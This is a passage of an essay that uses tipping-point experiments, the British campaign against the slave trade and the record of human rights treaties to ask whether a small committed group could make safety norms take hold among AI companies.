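The best-known experiment on tipping points tested a norm that required no sacrifice. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, a computer paired the members at random, showed both partners the same photograph of a face, and asked them to type a name for it. The partners earned ten cents if the names matched and lost ten cents if they didn't. Nobody knew how big the group was or whom they were playing. Every group soon settled on a single name.

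Then confederates whom the researchers had planted in each group all began typing the same new name and never gave it up. They were a committed minority, people who keep to the new conduct whatever others do. In five groups they made up at most 21% of the members and failed to get the new name adopted. By the end, only 6% of the other participants, on average, were using it, and others who had tried it had gone back to the old name. In the other five groups the confederates made up between 25% and 31% of the members, and most of the other participants switched each time. Two of the groups differed by a single confederate, and only the group with the extra one switched.

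Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is "not expected to be a universal value". In their simulations, the figure depended heavily on how many past encounters people remembered, rising from a little over 10% when they remembered four to about 40% when they remembered a hundred. Estimates from other settings vary even more. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) cites studies that put the critical share at 30 to 40% for conventions about gender in corporate leadership, and others in which minorities as small as 0.3% set off substantial change. Finnemore and Sikkink's proposed threshold of a third of states is close to the quarter found in naming groups, but this is probably a coincidence, since the quarter counts only people who will never give way and the third counts every state that has adopted the norm.

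The same difference explains how 25% can be enough when the payoff condition gives a threshold of 0.5 for a free norm. Each participant sees only their own recent partners, and some happen to meet the minority unusually often. In the simulations that best fitted the experiment, people remember about their last twelve encounters and use the name they have met most. If a quarter of all partners use the new name, the chance that at least seven of someone's last twelve did is about 1 in 70. If only 15% use it, the chance is about 1 in 1,500. In the group with the larger minority, enough people switch for others to start meeting the new name more often, and the share of people using it rises towards a half. In the group with the smaller minority, the few people who switch meet the old name again and go back to it.

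Friendship can have the same effect. Granovetter gives the example of someone with a threshold of 50% in a crowd of 100 people, 48 of whom have joined. This person has 20 friends in the crowd, and 15 of them have joined. If friends count twice as much as strangers, the share who seem to have joined is 52.5%, so the person joins. Small groups of close colleagues may therefore adopt a norm that is still rare in their field. *Enhancing the Cohesion and Influence of Minority Opinions Through Clustering* describes an earlier experiment by Centola, which found that health behaviours spread better through tightly clustered online networks than through random ones, because people heard about them from several contacts.

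### What if the new norm costs something?

Naming-game experiments show that a small group can change a convention when nobody cares which one is adopted. They are much weaker evidence about how norms spread when following them means losing money or a career. Participants had nothing to lose from the new name except a few mismatches during the change, and the confederates who promoted it were following instructions, whereas a researcher who holds out alone for a safety norm bears the losses personally.

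Centola and colleagues simulated people who prefer the old convention. A committed minority could win even when people valued a match on the old name twice as much as a match on the new one. But those people still wanted to match their partners, so once everyone used the new name, nobody had a reason to go back. Under the payoff condition, if the new conduct lowers a person's payoff by 0.5, that person would need to meet it in at least nine of their last twelve encounters before adopting it. When a quarter of the group practises it, the chance of that is about 1 in 2,500. If it lowers the payoff by 1.2, even twelve out of twelve would not be enough.

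Efferson (2021) makes a similar point about traffic in *Policy to activate cultural change to amplify policy*. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on 3 September 1967, and the new norm took hold almost at once. Language and driving are unusual because people only want to do what others do, they all want this equally, and their preferences don't change.

The experiment Efferson was discussing drops those assumptions. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) divided 1,020 students in a laboratory into 54 groups, most with 20 people. In each round, students were paired at random and each chose blue or green. Everyone earned more from blue at first, and blue became the norm. People's payoffs then changed at random, round by round, until everyone would earn more from green. Partners who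 chose different colours paid a penalty, which rose with the number of people in the group choosing the other colour, so the first person to try green paid the most.

In Andreoni and colleagues' model, the tipping point is 50% minus half the ratio of the benefit of green to the maximum penalty. If the benefit is 40% of the maximum penalty, the tipping point is 30%. The payoff condition gives the same answer if we treat the benefit as a negative cost. They predicted that groups would change when the tipping point was below about 35% and would rarely change when it was higher.

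| Condition | Tipping point | Groups that changed to green |
|---|---|---|
| Lower penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Higher benefit | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Participants set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Opinion poll in round 14 | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Groups of 10 | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for those who led the change | 43% | 3 of 6 |
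| Instant feedback on others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The model was right about 23 of the 24 groups in the first four conditions. But in the other five conditions, 16 of the 30 groups changed even though the tipping point was 43%. The economists suppose that people in those conditions were more confident that they could speed up the change, and they estimated how much more confident from the results. A tipping point calculated from costs and benefits is therefore a good guide only while nothing changes what people expect of one another.

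The baseline groups kept a norm that had come to harm them because each person was waiting for others to pay the cost of going first. Pluralistic ignorance cannot explain this, since everyone knew how and how fast preferences were changing. *Social Change and the Conformity Trap*, an early draft by Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2017), describes it as common knowledge that the old behaviour had become undesirable to almost everyone. Participants who could set the penalty themselves made the problem worse by raising it over time, apparently to avoid a messy transition. Those who had just lost a lot of money were especially likely to raise it.

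The opinion poll changed no payoffs. It probably worked because everyone saw the result at the same time and could take it as the signal to switch. Instant feedback seems to have discouraged people by quickly showing them that most others were still choosing blue. Even in groups that changed, most of those who switched first would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue. A reward for the four people who had chosen the winning colour longest produced leaders in every group, but half the groups still failed to tip because the people who might have switched next had no extra reason to.

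All these participants stood to gain from green once enough others chose it. *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies* (2026), a simulation study, makes the same assumption and finds that the new norm wins when its advantage is large enough to outweigh the pressure to conform. A norm that leaves its followers worse off is less likely to spread. *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021), which modeled environmental norms, found that tipping is less likely when a norm is burdensome and self-interest is widespread, and that the same intervention could tip one population and cause a backlash in another. Efferson adds that when two camps define themselves against each other, as some people did over face masks in the pandemic, there may be no tipping point, because winning over one camp gives the other a reason to refuse.

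### Paying to avoid a shared loss

People sometimes give something up to follow a norm. *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* (Szekely, Lipari and colleagues, 2021) reports a 30-day online experiment with 286 people in Spain. On 28 of those days, they played a game in groups of six, with new groups each day. Every player received 100 points and could put some of them into a common pot, which nobody got back. If the pot reached 300 points, all six kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they faced a 90% risk of losing everything in one half of the experiment and a 60% risk in the other.

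Groups reached the target 75% of the time under the higher risk and 48% under the lower one. Players who started with the higher risk kept giving more for a while after it fell, though their contributions slowly declined. On the last day, players could punish others, and those who had given less than 50 points received the most punishment.

Szekely and colleagues also asked players what they would give under different expectations about their group.

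| What most of the group does | What most of the group thinks each should give | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Gives less than 50 | Less than 50 | 34 |
| Gives at least 50 | Less than 50 | 44 |
| Gives less than 50 | At least 50 | 49 |
| Gives at least 50 | At least 50 | 52 |

Players responded more to what others approved of than to what others did. This is some reason to think public endorsement of a safety norm could affect behaviour while few people are following it. But 37% of the players did not respond to expectations, and about a quarter gave less when they expected others to give more.

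The game also made cooperation easier than the AI industry does. If all six players gave 50 points, each kept 50 for certain. If nobody gave anything, each kept 40 on average under the lower risk and 10 under the higher. Giving was therefore worthwhile as long as enough others gave, though the researchers say this might not hold if the risk fell below a half. The players knew the exact risk and saw every day what the rest of their group had given. AI companies dispute the size of the risk and cannot easily check what their rivals are doing. A company that holds back may also lose customers to one that doesn't, whereas no player could take another's points.

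### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Recent attempts to change behaviour by telling people about norms have had weak results. Geiger and colleagues told participants how many of their fellow citizens accept human-caused climate change, which had little effect except perhaps to make them slightly more willing to state their own view. *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations* tested a similar correction across countries. It made no difference to tree planting in countries with loose norms, and in countries with strict norms, people who received it planted fewer trees than those who did not.

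Messages that a norm is gaining ground have done no better. Regression to the Meat's *Burdens of proof for dynamic norms interventions*, a researcher's review updated in April 2026, cites a meta-analysis in which such messages had a negligible effect on preference for vegetarian meals, about 0.07 of a standard deviation. It also describes a 2025 study of seven British university cafeterias where diners became less likely to buy vegetarian meals after signs with such messages went up, though the signs were not randomly assigned.

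None of these studies placed a committed minority in a real community, so they don't refute the theory of tipping points. They do count against the hope that publishing a survey of AI researchers would change how the field behaves. A message can correct someone's estimate of *p*, but if following the norm would mean giving up too much, the correction gives them no more reason to follow it.

Bad examples may also spread more easily than good ones. In the experiment reported in *Contagion and escalation of rule violations*, people who saw others break a rule became much more likely to break it themselves, while seeing others keep it had little effect. If laboratories react the same way, one that openly skips its safety tests could weaken the norm more than several careful ones strengthen it.

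When a norm is too hard to adopt at once, campaigners can ask for less. *A Stepping Stone Approach to Norm Transitions* (Gulesci, Jindani and colleagues, 2025) studies this strategy with data on female genital cutting in Somalia, where the milder Sunna form has almost completely replaced the severe Pharaonic form. In the paper's model, the milder practice can make it easier to abandon cutting altogether, or it can become the new norm and stay. The outcome depends on how large the social penalties are compared with what people themselves gain from the change. AI campaigners who start with the easiest safety norm face the same uncertainty. Laboratories that get used to publishing test results may find it easier to hold back a model that fails, or they may publish the failure and release the model anyway.

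## How did opposition to the slave trade become law and then an international rule?

The British campaigners who formed a committee against the slave trade in 1787 decided to attack the trade that carried captives across the Atlantic and leave slavery in the colonies alone. Thomas Clarkson, one of the founders, later explained that planters who could no longer buy Africans would have to give better treatment to the people they already held. Parliament also had a clear right to regulate trade, but its right to interfere with property in the colonies was doubtful. Parliament banned the British trade in 1807. Slavery did not die out as the campaigners had hoped, so they had to start a new campaign in 1823, this time against slavery itself. Ships under other flags kept the Atlantic trade going until 1867.

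### Condemnation without action

The political scientists Kaufmann and Pape (1999) write in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* that by the middle of the eighteenth century most Britons had long thought slavery immoral, but that no significant group wanted to do anything about it before the early 1780s. In 1750 the MP Horace Walpole called the slave trade a "horrid traffic" in a private letter but did not say so in the Commons, as the sociologist Stamatov (2014) notes in *Beyond and against capitalism*. In 1783 a court heard an insurance claim over the *Zong*, a slave ship whose crew had thrown 133 captives overboard. Morgan (2010), in *Ending the Slave Trade*, quotes the Lord Chief Justice's remark that the case was the same "as if horses had been thrown overboard". The Commons dismissed the first Quaker petition for abolition that same year.

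The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, whose book *Moral Capital* is about why the British movement began when it did, thinks this gap between belief and action is normal. He told the magazine Asterisk that people who find something wrong usually carry on because they can't easily see how to act and can easily find a justification. He compares this to eating meat, which he says we know to be cruel and unnecessary. By the 1770s, American patriots were blaming British merchants for slavery, and the British were blaming American slaveholders. Such blame is a sign of a norm by Finnemore and Sikkink's test, but very little changed. The bodily harm had been obvious all along, so it can't explain why action came when it did.

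Quakers were the first to act, and they started with themselves. They had owned slaves since they arrived in the Americas. But the Society of Friends had no fixed creed and gave dissenters unusual room, so a few purists could argue that slaveholding was un-Quaker, and giving it up became a test of belonging. Stamatov describes how reformers in Britain gradually took over the society's governing bodies and put intense pressure on its wealthy members to accept the abolitionist programme. The argument also reached the Methodist leader John Wesley, who borrowed from a 1767 book by the American Quaker Anthony Benezet for his own *Thoughts on Slavery*.

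Other early American objections to the slave trade had less to do with conscience. After the Seven Years' War ended in 1763, leading colonists from Massachusetts to Virginia tried to restrict or stop slave imports. Morgan thinks that antislavery opinion played some part but that the colonists cared more about controlling who came to their shores. They also had little need for imports, because the enslaved population was growing through births.

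The American Revolution then made slavery a political question in Britain. Before then, Brown argues, slavery had benefited everyone in the empire except the enslaved, so nobody in power gained by raising it. Once the political elite had split over America, each side could gain by blaming the other for slavery. Defeat also gave people a religious reason to oppose slavery, because many took the loss of the colonies in 1783 as a sign of God's anger. Kaufmann and Pape think this helps explain why the movement grew in that decade and not earlier. Brown claims only that the revolution made a movement possible, not that it caused one.

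### From petitions to the Act of 1807

Quakers and other Dissenters (Protestants outside the Church of England) supplied nearly all the money and organisation. The movement preferred its public leaders to be conservative Anglicans, such as Clarkson and William Wilberforce, its spokesman in Parliament, who alarmed the people in power less. The committees sent Parliament 102 petitions in 1788, with probably more than 60,000 signatures. In 1791–92 they sent 519 with about 390,000 signatures, equal to nearly a fifth of the number of adult men in the country.

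769 cutlers in Sheffield petitioned Parliament in 1789 to end the slave trade, although they expected to lose exports to Africa as a result. Other opponents of the trade stopped buying slave-grown sugar. *The Moral Geography of British Anti-Slavery Responsibilities* (2012) argues that a sense of national complicity, more than compassion for distant strangers, moved people to sign petitions and give up sugar. Brown says Clarkson also saw the cause as a way to make his name, but doesn't think this made him insincere.

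In 1792 the Commons voted to abolish the slave trade gradually, as the minister Henry Dundas had proposed. In *Henry Dundas*, Mullen (2021) calls him a "great delayer" of abolition. The Lords did not agree even to gradual abolition. The French Revolution then made reform look dangerous, especially abolition, because France had abolished slavery and French republicans supported abolition. Bills failed repeatedly until 1805.

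Wilberforce could count on about thirty committed MPs, and the planters and merchants of the West India interest on roughly as many, so the outcome depended on the rest of Parliament. Kaufmann and Pape call what happened a "saintly logroll". In an ordinary logroll, two groups trade votes on each other's favourite issues. The "Saints", as opponents called Wilberforce's group, had no votes to trade because they could not compromise on slavery and agreed on little else. They could offer respectability instead. Conservatives needed to look responsive to the public, and abolition was easier to concede than votes for more men or equal rights for Catholics, since its costs would fall mainly overseas. For the rival Whigs, abolition was the only one of their reforms with a chance of passing.

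Napoleon restored slavery in the French colonies in 1802, which allowed British abolitionists to present their cause as patriotic. Britain's naval victory at Trafalgar in 1805 made its empire safer. The prime minister, William Pitt, died in January 1806, and a Whig-led coalition took office. That year it banned the supply of slaves to colonies recently captured from France, and in 1807 it ended the British slave trade altogether.

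Britain was also influenced by what other governments were doing. The US Congress passed its ban three weeks before the British one, and Blackburn, in *Gunboat Abolitionism*, writes that Parliament had wanted to deny the Americans the moral credit. Denmark had acted earlier, with a decree of 1792 that took effect in 1803. Its ministers were convinced that Britain and France were about to abolish the trade and would then put pressure on smaller countries. In Granovetter's terms, Denmark acted because it expected enough other countries to abolish the trade to meet its threshold. Britain did so about fifteen years later than the ministers expected, and they were wrong about France.

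### Was slavery already failing?

There is a much simpler explanation, which is that slavery had stopped paying. Eric Williams, a historian who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that the sugar colonies were in decline, that industrial Britain no longer needed them, and that abolitionists used moral outrage to hide economic motives. This is still the common view, says Walvin, in *Why Did Britain Abolish the Slave Trade?*

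Most specialists have rejected it for 1807. In *Econocide* (1977) the historian Seymour Drescher replied that the colonies were thriving when Parliament acted and that Britain knowingly damaged its own economy. The figures support Drescher. British ships carried 52% of the captives who crossed the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and the share was rising. British colonies grew more than half the world's sugar, and trade with the West Indies peaked at 21% of British overseas trade in 1803–1807. The decline came after abolition, and by 1850 Britain's share of world sugar production had fallen to 15%.

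A subtler version of the economic explanation is that capitalism turned people against slavery by changing their values rather than their profits. Stamatov objects that merchants and industrialists in France and Catalonia lived under the same economic system but firmly supported slavery.

Economic interests did matter in a narrower way, because planters disagreed among themselves. Those on older islands such as Barbados already had enough workers, and a ban would raise the value of the people they enslaved and slow newer rivals such as Demerara. Morgan cites a report that in 1792 the planters' own society would have accepted abolition if Parliament had set the date at 1800 instead of 1796. Some of the people the law restrained therefore had little to lose, so 1807 is weaker evidence for the power of moral persuasion than it appears from the totals.

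### Haiti, Jamaica and emancipation

Enslaved people resisted slavery before Parliament acted against it. According to research by the historian Simon Newman, summarised in Legal History Blog's *Newman on the End of Slavery in Britain* (2025), most people of colour in Britain were already free, and many had freed themselves, when an English court heard the case of James Somerset, who had escaped from his owner, in 1772. Captives also rebelled on about one slave voyage in ten.

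Morgan doubts that resistance by enslaved people explains the timing of the British movement, because that resistance was constant. There were no slave revolts in the British West Indies in the 1780s, when the campaign grew rapidly. Dutch colonists probably faced the most vigorous resistance, yet no abolition movement took hold in the Netherlands.

The largest slave revolt began in 1791 in Saint-Domingue, a French sugar colony. The rebels ended slavery there, defeated the army that Napoleon sent to restore it, and founded Haiti in 1804. Haiti freed its slaves a generation before Britain did in 1833, although Kaufmann and Pape describe Britain as the first state to free its own. The revolt at first hurt the abolitionist cause in Britain. Blackburn writes that it helped to doom all reform for a time and to persuade Wilberforce to stop pressing the issue. After 1804 Haiti and Britain had a common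 enemy in France, and being associated with the revolt did abolitionists less harm.

A revolt in Jamaica in 1831 had a more direct effect. Planters' militias killed hundreds of black people, burned Methodist and Baptist churches and tried to court-martial two missionaries, which enraged Dissenters in Britain. The revolt also cost slaveholders money. Leon-Ablan (2024), in *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire*, an unfinished draft, finds that slave prices in Jamaica fell after a large revolt while spending on security rose. MPs were more likely to vote for abolition if many of their constituents owned slaves in colonies that had revolted, an effect Leon-Ablan puts at 37 to 43 votes. These owners had apparently decided that compensation was worth more than a risky asset they could hardly sell. This supports part of Williams's argument for 1833, though here the enslaved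 themselves lowered the value of slavery.

The Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to many middle-class men, and Dissenters, about 6% of adults, became roughly 21% of the electorate. Between 140 and 200 of the MPs elected that year had pledged to support emancipation. In May 1833 campaigners delivered 5,020 petitions with nearly 1.5 million signatures.

Parliament passed the law that summer on terms that suited the owners. They received £20 million, about 5% of Britain's annual output, and the enslaved received nothing. Most abolitionists had opposed compensation because they believed nobody could own a person, but an upper-class Parliament would not set a precedent against property rights. The law also required freed people to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" for some years. After another round of petitions, the government ended apprenticeship in August 1838.

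### Treaties and warships

Abolitionists expected other countries to follow when Britain banned its slave trade in 1807. Between 1808 and 1826 the United States, France, Spain, Portugal and Brazil agreed in principle to stop trading in slaves, but none accepted effective terms, above all a right for British warships to search ships flying their flags. Slave traders could therefore use whichever flag still protected them. From 1811 to 1850, ships carried an average of 525,000 captives across the Atlantic per decade.

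Britain responded with money, diplomacy and force. It increased its patrols off West Africa from fewer than ten ships before 1835 to about thirty by the mid-1840s. In 1839 Parliament authorised the navy to search Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent, and in 1845 it did the same for Brazilian ships. In June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships. Brazil moved to enforce its own ban that September. France freed its colonial slaves during the revolution of 1848, the United States agreed to mutual searches in 1862, and Cuba banned slave imports in 1867.

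The patrols captured some 1,600 ships and took about 150,000 people off them. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan found that the patrols themselves reduced the trade only modestly and that Brazil's ban had a much larger effect. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80% of the trade. This is compatible with Gwee and Tan's finding because the 80% includes the effect of British pressure that made Brazil and Cuba close their markets.

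Gwee and Tan also examined how MPs voted on proposals to end the patrols, which at their peak used more than 14% of the fleet and brought Britain no direct economic benefit. They found that principled opposition to the slave trade explained support for the patrols better than any other factor. Kaufmann and Pape put more weight on the fear of losing Dissenters' votes, since elections were close and Dissenters could decide them. The two explanations are hard to separate, because voters who cared about slavery would have chosen MPs who cared about it too.

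### The cost, and who was willing to bear it

Kaufmann and Pape call the campaign of 1807 to 1867 the most expensive international moral action in modern history. They estimate that about 5,000 British people died in it, mostly from disease, and that it cost an average of 1.78% of national income a year. By comparison, rich countries gave an average of 0.23% in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996.

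| Source of loss | Share of national income per year |
|---|---|
| Diplomatic, legal and naval effort | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slaveholders | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Lost slave trade, including supplies to traders | 0.55% |
| Reduced exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Reduced exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24% |

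These items add up to 1.95%, not 1.78%. The difference equals the loss of exports to West Africa, so Kaufmann and Pape may have left that item out of their total to avoid counting it twice.

Most of the total is income that Britons would have earned if slavery had continued. The historian Lester makes this point against campaigners for a monument to the navy's West Africa Squadron, who had presented the whole sum as the cost of the patrols. The suppression effort itself is the smallest item in the table. Forgone income is still a sacrifice, and an AI company would make the same kind by holding back a product. But giving up gains from a practice that Britain had come to regard as a crime is different from paying nearly 2% of its income to help strangers.

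Kaufmann and Pape use the British case to test a common account of how moral norms spread, in which people come to believe that all human beings matter equally and campaigners in different countries help one another change their governments. Britain should have been easy to explain this way, since that belief was spreading and abolitionists in Britain, France and America were in close contact.

They found little sign of either process. The Dissenters believed that God punished nations for their sins, so they saw ending slavery as part of saving England. To them, slavery was part of the same corruption as the aristocracy and the established Church, which barred them from universities and many offices and owned two plantations in Barbados. The abolitionists had little respect for African cultures and wanted to turn Africans into pious Christians and docile workers. Foreign support did little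 to help the movement. American Quakers had a minor influence at the very beginning, and the link with France did so much damage that the movement took more than ten years to recover.

Kaufmann and Pape built their theory from this one case, so they concede that it can't show how widely the theory applies. They may also draw the contrast too sharply. The Dissenters condemned slavery because they believed that Africans had reason and souls like their own, which is a universalist belief even if a sect holds it. And the American influence came before the norm had many supporters, which is when it should matter most according to the life-cycle model. The stronger finding is that people made large sacrifices for the sake of their own community's moral standing. AI researchers might likewise give up more to keep their profession honourable than to protect people they will never meet.

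### Persuasion, bargaining, payment and force

Persuasion worked mainly on British people who did not trade in slaves. Stamatov finds that no British slave trader joined the abolitionists. The traders often argued in public about how to organise their business but never acknowledged the suffering of their captives. Bargaining got the law through, because thirty committed MPs could pass nothing by themselves. Payment won over people who could have blocked or delayed emancipation, as well as foreign governments. By 1853 Britain had paid Spain more than £1.1 million and Portugal more than £2.8 million. Where neither money nor treaties worked, as in Brazil, Britain used force.

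The 1807 ban on the slave trade did not by itself end slaveholding, which persisted in the Cape Colony. Martins (2026) studied households there in *Capital and Coercion* and concluded that smaller owners valued slaves as a store of wealth and as security for loans.

A cascade in the strict sense, where people join mainly because others have, is easiest to see in the British petitions. The number of signatures rose more than sixfold in about four years. Stamatov thinks many people signed because it was popular, and cites Kuran's work on people who adjust their public views to suit their neighbours. Nobody recorded the signers' motives, so some of the rise could have come from people who were newly persuaded. In either case, the signatures show only that public endorsement spread, and signing took little effort.

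Governments' promises spread quickly as well. Sweden, the Netherlands, France, Spain and Portugal all renounced the trade, at least in principle, between 1814 and 1817. Finnemore and Sikkink count rewards and sanctions as part of a cascade, so these promises may qualify as one, although nearly all the pressure came from one country. But in the late 1840s traders were still shipping more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa, close to the highest level ever.

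The importing countries stopped one at a time over the next two decades. *Possibilities and Limits of International Cooperation* (2021) describes a growing international consensus from the mid-1840s that slavery was a "crime against humanity". But the United States ended slavery only through a civil war, in 1865, and Cuba and Brazil kept it until the 1880s. Brown believes no country abolished slavery without Britain's example or its force. Haiti is a clear exception, but otherwise the claim fits a norm that one great power imposed better than one that spread because enough countries had already adopted it.

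Most abolitionists were trying to stop other people from trading in slaves. They gave up sugar, time and some tax money, but seldom their livelihoods. AI researchers who adopted a safety norm would be restraining their own work, which makes them more like the slave traders, none of whom joined the abolitionists, or the slaveholding Quakers. The Quakers are the more hopeful precedent because they changed their conduct under pressure from people whose good opinion they valued. But Quaker reformers had won control of the Quakers' governing bodies, while AI researchers who favour restraint do not control the companies that employ them.

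## Did human rights norms change conduct or only commitments?

Governments renounced the slave trade after 1814, but traders ignored their promises for decades. Human rights treaties raise the same doubt, on a larger scale, about whether commitments change conduct. By 2001, according to *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, 2005), 191 states had ratified the UN convention on children's rights and 124 had ratified the Convention against Torture. Yet governments in much of the world went on torturing and killing people. The evidence is better than for the slave trade, because researchers have scored how governments treat their people for every year since 1976.

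*The Transatlantic Relationship and the future Global Governance* distinguishes commitment (accepting a norm as valid and binding) from compliance (sustained conduct that conforms to it). A state usually commits by ratifying a treaty, while a company commits by stating that it will treat a voluntary code as obligatory.

### A declaration without a movement

The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. In *The Last Utopia* (2010), the historian Samuel Moyn argues that it mattered very little for nearly thirty years. Anticolonial movements wanted independent states more than individual rights against the state. Human rights became a popular cause only in the 1970s, when people who had lost faith in socialism and national liberation were looking for a more modest ideal. Moyn dates the turning point to 1977, when Jimmy Carter took office promising a foreign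 policy based on human rights, Amnesty International won the Nobel Peace Prize, and the *New York Times* used the phrase "human rights" nearly five times as often as in any earlier year.

Other historians think this account starts too late. Steven Jensen credits Jamaica, Ghana and other newly independent states with promoting human rights at the UN in the 1960s, and the treaty against racial discrimination dates from 1965. Sikkink points out that Latin American governments adopted a declaration of rights months before the UN did. But diplomats made most of these efforts, and Moyn's claim is about when large numbers of people took up the cause. On either view, governments promised to respect human rights long before many people organised to hold them to that promise.

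### How a boomerang works

Keck and Sikkink describe how activists can get round a government that won't listen. A local group sends evidence of abuses to allies abroad, such as Amnesty International. The allies publicise the evidence and lobby foreign governments, aid donors and international organisations. These then press the offending government to change, for example by making aid depend on better treatment of prisoners. Keck and Sikkink call this a boomerang, because the complaint leaves the country and comes back with more force. The local group may also gain money and some physical protection, since an attack on its members attracts attention abroad.

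One round of international pressure on a government is rarely enough. The political scientist Thomas Risse and Sikkink combine several rounds into a five-phase "spiral model" in a 1999 chapter, reprinted in Risse's *Domestic Politics and Norm Diffusion in International Relations*. They and Stephen Ropp tested the model on countries from Chile to Indonesia.

| Phase | What the government does | What can stop progress |
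|---|---|---|
| Repression | Silences its opponents | No information reaches allies abroad |
| Denial | Calls criticism interference in its internal affairs | It needs little from other states, or an armed revolt lets it portray critics as accomplices of terrorists |
| Tactical concessions | Frees some prisoners or signs an agreement | It kills or jails the few leaders of a small movement |
| Prescriptive status | Ratifies treaties, changes its laws and answers its critics | Foreign attention fades once the worst abuses decline |
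| Rule-consistent behaviour | Follows the norm out of habit, and courts enforce it | |

The concessions phase is the riskiest for both sides. Leaders tend to assume that their words commit them to little, so they make small changes to win back aid and underestimate how much the opposition at home will grow. Once they have accepted the norm in public, they can no longer dismiss criticism as foreign meddling. They have to dispute the facts instead, and each answer gives their critics something to check. Risse and Sikkink describe such leaders as "entrapped" in their own rhetoric. They think that some leaders come to believe what they keep saying, but the model doesn't depend on it. In the Philippines, Ferdinand Marcos adopted some human rights norms for tactical reasons, and his successor, Corazon Aquino, took them seriously.

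The process can also fail. Kenya's government returned to repression in the early 1990s when the pressure eased. Haiti's military rulers held out through economic collapse and universal condemnation until they faced an invasion in 1994. Risse and Sikkink conclude that the governments most sensitive to pressure are those that care about their image abroad, rather than the poorest ones. This fits the hypothesis that insecure states adopt norms most eagerly.

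Most of the eleven countries in the study reached the fourth phase between 1985 and 1995, although they had little else in common. Risse and Sikkink take this as a sign that the cause was international. That seems right, but the cause may not have been the norm. The Cold War ended in the same decade, and many repressive governments lost a superpower that had been willing to defend or overlook their abuses.

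### Guatemala

In the 1960s and 1970s, Guatemalan state agents often abducted opponents, who were never seen again. Amnesty International did not document these disappearances until 1976, because it had concentrated on political prisoners. When foreign pressure began in the late 1970s, the government attacked the local activists on whom that pressure depended, and it also resisted economic sanctions.

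Guatemala ratified its first global human rights treaty, on discrimination against women, in 1982, while its army was massacring Maya villagers. By 1992 it had ratified all six main treaties. In 1993 Ramiro de León Carpio, the country's human rights ombudsman, became president. Risse and Sikkink think that leaders in his position can use foreign pressure against domestic opponents such as the army. But they treat Guatemala as an exception to their expectation that governments that accept a norm will eventually follow it.

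Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui are harsher, and use Guatemala as an example of an empty promise because its recorded abuses reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995, after it had ratified all the treaties. But the truth commission that followed the 1996 peace agreement found that the killing had peaked in the early 1980s. The yearly scores seem not to reflect a large improvement, perhaps because far more people were watching for abuses by the 1990s.

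In 2013 a Guatemalan court found Efraín Ríos Montt, who had ruled during the worst of the massacres, guilty of genocide. The Constitutional Court annulled the verdict ten days later. Survivors and prosecutors had used human rights norms to convict a former head of state, but it took them thirty years, and they still needed judges who would uphold the conviction.

### The Helsinki Final Act

In August 1975 the Soviet Union, the United States, Canada and nearly every European state signed the Helsinki Final Act. To get the West to accept Europe's post-war borders, Soviet leaders agreed to clauses on human rights and on contact between people in East and West. The Act was not a treaty, and no court could enforce it. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled in his memoirs that several Politburo members worried about foreign interference, and that the foreign minister, Andrei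 Gromyko, assured them that the government would keep control of domestic affairs. The Politburo had thought much less about how Soviet citizens might use the text than about how foreign diplomats might.

Soviet newspapers printed the Helsinki Final Act in full. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and a few other dissidents formed a group in Moscow to collect evidence of violations and send it to the governments that had signed. The Czechoslovak dissidents who published Charter 77 in January 1977 also cited the Act. In the United States, Congress set up a commission to monitor it, and private campaigners founded Helsinki Watch, which grew into Human Rights Watch. The Act also provided for follow-up conferences, where Western diplomats could read out the names of prisoners to the governments holding them.

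The immediate result was more prisoners. The police arrested Orlov in February 1977, and by September 1982 so few members of the Moscow group were still free that it disbanded. In *The Helsinki Effect* (2001), the political scientist Daniel Thomas argues that the Act nevertheless helped to bring down communist rule, because it gave scattered opponents a common language and tied better relations with the West to human rights. It is hard to establish how much the Act helped, since the Soviet economy was also failing and Mikhail Gorbachev chose not to send troops to save allied governments in 1989. The case is better evidence that activists can use an insincere promise than that the promise brought down a regime.

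### Did ratification reduce repression?

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui looked for the effects of treaties in 153 states between 1976 and 1999. They scored each state each year on a five-point scale for how common murder, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment were. They compared these scores with the number of main treaties the state had ratified and the number of international non-governmental organisations (NGOs) its citizens belonged to, allowing for wealth, trade, population, democracy and the state's past record.

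The table gives the chance, in their model, that an otherwise average state practised "widespread" repression, the middle point on the scale.

| Type of state | No treaties ratified | All six ratified |
|---|---|---|
| Autocracy with no NGO links | 32% | 46% |
| Autocracy with strong NGO links | 24% | 37% |
| Democracy with no NGO links | 21% | 33% |
| Democracy with strong NGO links | 14% | 26% |

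Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui call this a "paradox of empty promises". A government ratifies because it gains respectability and nobody will enforce the treaty, and it may even use that respectability as cover for worse abuses. But as more states ratify, the norm becomes harder to reject, and NGOs can use it against any government, including those that never ratified. In *International Human Rights Law and the Politics of Legitimation*, Hafner-Burton, Tsutsui and Meyer likewise argue that states with very bad records ratify about as often as states with good ones because ratifying places little burden on them.

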